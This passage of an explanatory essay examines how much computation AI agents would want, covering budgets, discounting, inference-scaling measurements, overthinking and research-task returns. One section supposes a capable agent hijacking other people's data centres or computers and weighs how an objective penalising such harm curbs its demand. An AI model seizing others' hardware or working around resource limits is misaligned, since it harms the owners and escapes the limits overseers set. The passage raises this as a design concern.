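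Finding the best sequence of computations also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that this problem is intractable in general and that a good reasoner may do worse by trying to solve it perfectly than by not thinking about it at all. A little planning, such as looking one step ahead, can work better than either.

Many programs make the choice easier because they can give an answer whenever they are interrupted, and the answer improves the longer they run. Shlomo Zilberstein and other researchers call these *anytime algorithms*, and the graph of answer quality against running time a *performance profile*. It is a return curve with time in place of computation. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, subtracts the harm a delay does to a patient from the benefit of a more precise medical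 calculation. The difference peaks and then falls even though the calculation keeps getting more precise, so it may be better to stop before the calculation is finished.

### Very few samples

An agent that thinks longer about one decision may have less time to make others. Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum found in *One and Done?* (2014) that when sampling takes time, making many quick decisions, each based on very few samples, can earn more overall than making fewer, better ones.

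Suppose each decision has two options, and the agent gains a point for choosing the right one and loses a point for choosing the wrong one. The agent guesses at random, picking each option with the probability it thinks that option is right, and goes with the majority of its guesses. If every degree of belief is equally common, the agent chooses correctly 67 per cent of the time with one guess, 70 per cent with three, and 75 per cent with unlimited guesses.

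One guess per decision then earns the most points per hour unless acting on a decision takes more than nine times as long as a guess. If acting takes 100 times as long, the best number of guesses is still only nine. An agent with a long queue of problems therefore loses a lot of time for the others when it computes longer on one, even if its hardware is free.

### Deadlines, discounting and budgets

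A deadline limits how long an agent can compute, but it may increase the number of machines it wants. An agent with 1,000 machine-hours of work could finish on one machine in six weeks. With a ten-hour deadline, it needs 100 machines. A deadline does more to limit demand for hardware when each step depends on the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

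Discounting means valuing a result less the later it arrives, and it can backfire in the same way. Suppose a proof is worth 100 points and takes 1,000 machine-years. Each machine costs a hundredth of a point to buy and nothing to run. An agent that doesn't discount buys one machine and waits a thousand years. If the proof loses value at 5 per cent a year, the agent does best to buy about 680 machines, which finish in under 18 months. At 10 per cent a year, it buys about 950. It gives up on the proof only if a year's delay cuts the proof's value to about a fortieth or less.

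Discounting discourages projects that take a very long time to build. At 5 per cent a year, a result 300 years away is worth less than a millionth of the same result today, so an agent has little reason to turn planets into hardware if that takes centuries. But the project can still be worthwhile if the agent gives up almost nothing by starting it.

A fixed budget works at any price and for any return curve, but people may set it too low, as with the search for a proof. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A budget of 29 million would have used almost as much computation without earning the reward for finishing.

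An agent can also get around a budget by using more of whatever the budget leaves out. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each AI model 40 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, to run experiments, but didn't count the model's thinking towards that limit. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while an experiment ran, for up to 200,000 tokens. It then needed about 28 per cent less chip time to reach the same score, but the whole run cost 53 per cent more. The estimate of chip time saved is uncertain, and there may have been no saving. A budget in money covers both resources, but it buys more computation every time prices fall.

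### Hardware that costs the agent almost nothing

One objection to all these formulas is that a very capable agent might not pay market prices. If it can take over other people's computers or build its own from raw matter, *c* could be close to zero. The effect depends on the curve. With *V* = 100 as before and a price of 10^−30, the agent on the quick curve buys about 714 units, which is still a trivial amount. The agent on the slow curve buys about 10^27, and the one with logarithmic returns buys 10^32.

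The price an agent pays for computation depends on whose losses its objective counts. Suppose it can hijack a data centre with $100 worth of effort, costing the owners $1 million worth of computing. If it ignores their loss, it pays a ten-thousandth of the market price. If its objective counts even a tenth of the loss, its price rises about a thousandfold, and an agent with logarithmic returns uses about a thousandth as much computation. Designers can therefore greatly reduce such an agent's demand even if they weigh other people's interests imperfectly.

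But an objective that penalises harm to others covers only the harms its designers included or described well enough for the agent to recognise. The weight on those harms must also rise with the value of the goal. In the first three formulas, demand depends only on the ratio of *V* to *c*, so an agent that values a proof a million times as much behaves as if computation were a million times cheaper. A designer could therefore reduce demand by making the goal worth less to the agent.

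### Measured curves for reasoning

Real models' return curves differ in shape. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They gave each model at least five million tokens per attempt, summarised its earlier work when its context window filled up, and let it submit up to 999 answers. They then compared the final results with the models' results at the point where evaluations usually stop. The last column of the table converts each gain to a common scale.

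| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Limit tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
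| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only a little, but the limit also rose only a little, and all six models were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

More computation is worth most to an agent that can recognise its best answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't. Even the 8.3 is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, including answers it later abandoned. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

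AISI found in March 2026 that returns on hacking tasks were roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of tokens adding about the same amount to the success rate. Its later work suggests this happens because the tokens a task needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so each larger budget is enough for another group of harder tasks. Extra attempts had a similar effect on the collections of problems described earlier.

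Measuring the same ability differently can change the shape of the curve. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. If that trend continued, and an agent valued each extra hour of task length equally, a tenfold fall in price would raise its demand about 700-fold instead of tenfold. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, but an agent that cares about task length clearly has more use for computation than one that cares about its success rate.

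Any given model's performance eventually levels off as it uses more computation to answer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found this plateau in models from every release period it examined, though newer models could make use of more tokens. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much at run time to perform equally well.

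### When longer thinking lowers the score

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote very easy questions and added distractions. A typical question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent when it reasoned at length.

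On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. The extra reasoning may not have caused the drop, because a model may write a long answer after it has already gone wrong. The result for Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because the researchers also varied how much reasoning they asked for. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not cause a similar drop.

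Extra reasoning is wasted much more often than it does harm. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly asked six openly available models for an answer partway through their reasoning. On average, 64 per cent of a model's reasoning came after the point where its accuracy was highest. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, and the rest lowered it more often than they raised it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) points out that cutting waste saves tokens but doesn't by itself prevent the errors.

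*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. If training leaves a model with a slightly wrong rule for improving its answer, each application of the rule also amplifies the error. The best number of steps is then finite, and better training increases it.

An agent on such a curve should stop even if computation is free. But this limit applies only to a single line of reasoning. The agent could start again many times and vote on the results, or use the spare hardware to train a better model.

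### Research tasks

Research has no natural finish, so research tasks can show how long returns last. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks on which the best possible score is far above what experts reach. In every run, the model being tested proposed experiments and the same separate AI system carried them out. The researchers compared each model with the best of at least two human experts per task.

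The experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. But at the end of the 40 hours, the model's improvement over a simple starting solution was only 14 per cent larger than theirs, so returns to experiments were diminishing steeply. Newer models keep improving for longer, however. After the first 30 hours, 43 per cent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's.

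Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for hardware. If an agent gets 2.3 times as much useful work from each unit of hardware, it buys exactly as many units as before when returns are logarithmic. It buys only 10 per cent fewer on the slow curve with α = 0.15, and about half as many on the quick curve at a price of 0.001.

People working with AI show a similar speed-up. In a single-task pilot, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026).

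These tasks all have scores that a program can calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none useful. Where nobody can score intermediate attempts, an agent has little to guide extra computation, so its returns may flatten long before they reach a ceiling.

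Very long runs are still rare. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs in which AI agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 closed about 41 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record on the first day. By day 8.7 it had closed 82 per cent. Each of the three diminishing curves can pass through those two points, if the human record is the ceiling for the first two:

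| Assumed curve | Gap closed by day 30 | If the price falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Quick approach | 99 per cent | 45 more days |
| Slow approach (α = 0.55) | 91 per cent | 87 times as long |
| Logarithmic growth | all of it, by day 23 | 1,000 times as long |

The curves differ by less than 15 percentage points on day 30, but they imply very different demand for computation once it becomes cheap. The human record is also unlikely to be the true ceiling, so an agent that fitted the first curve might stop just before it could have beaten the record.
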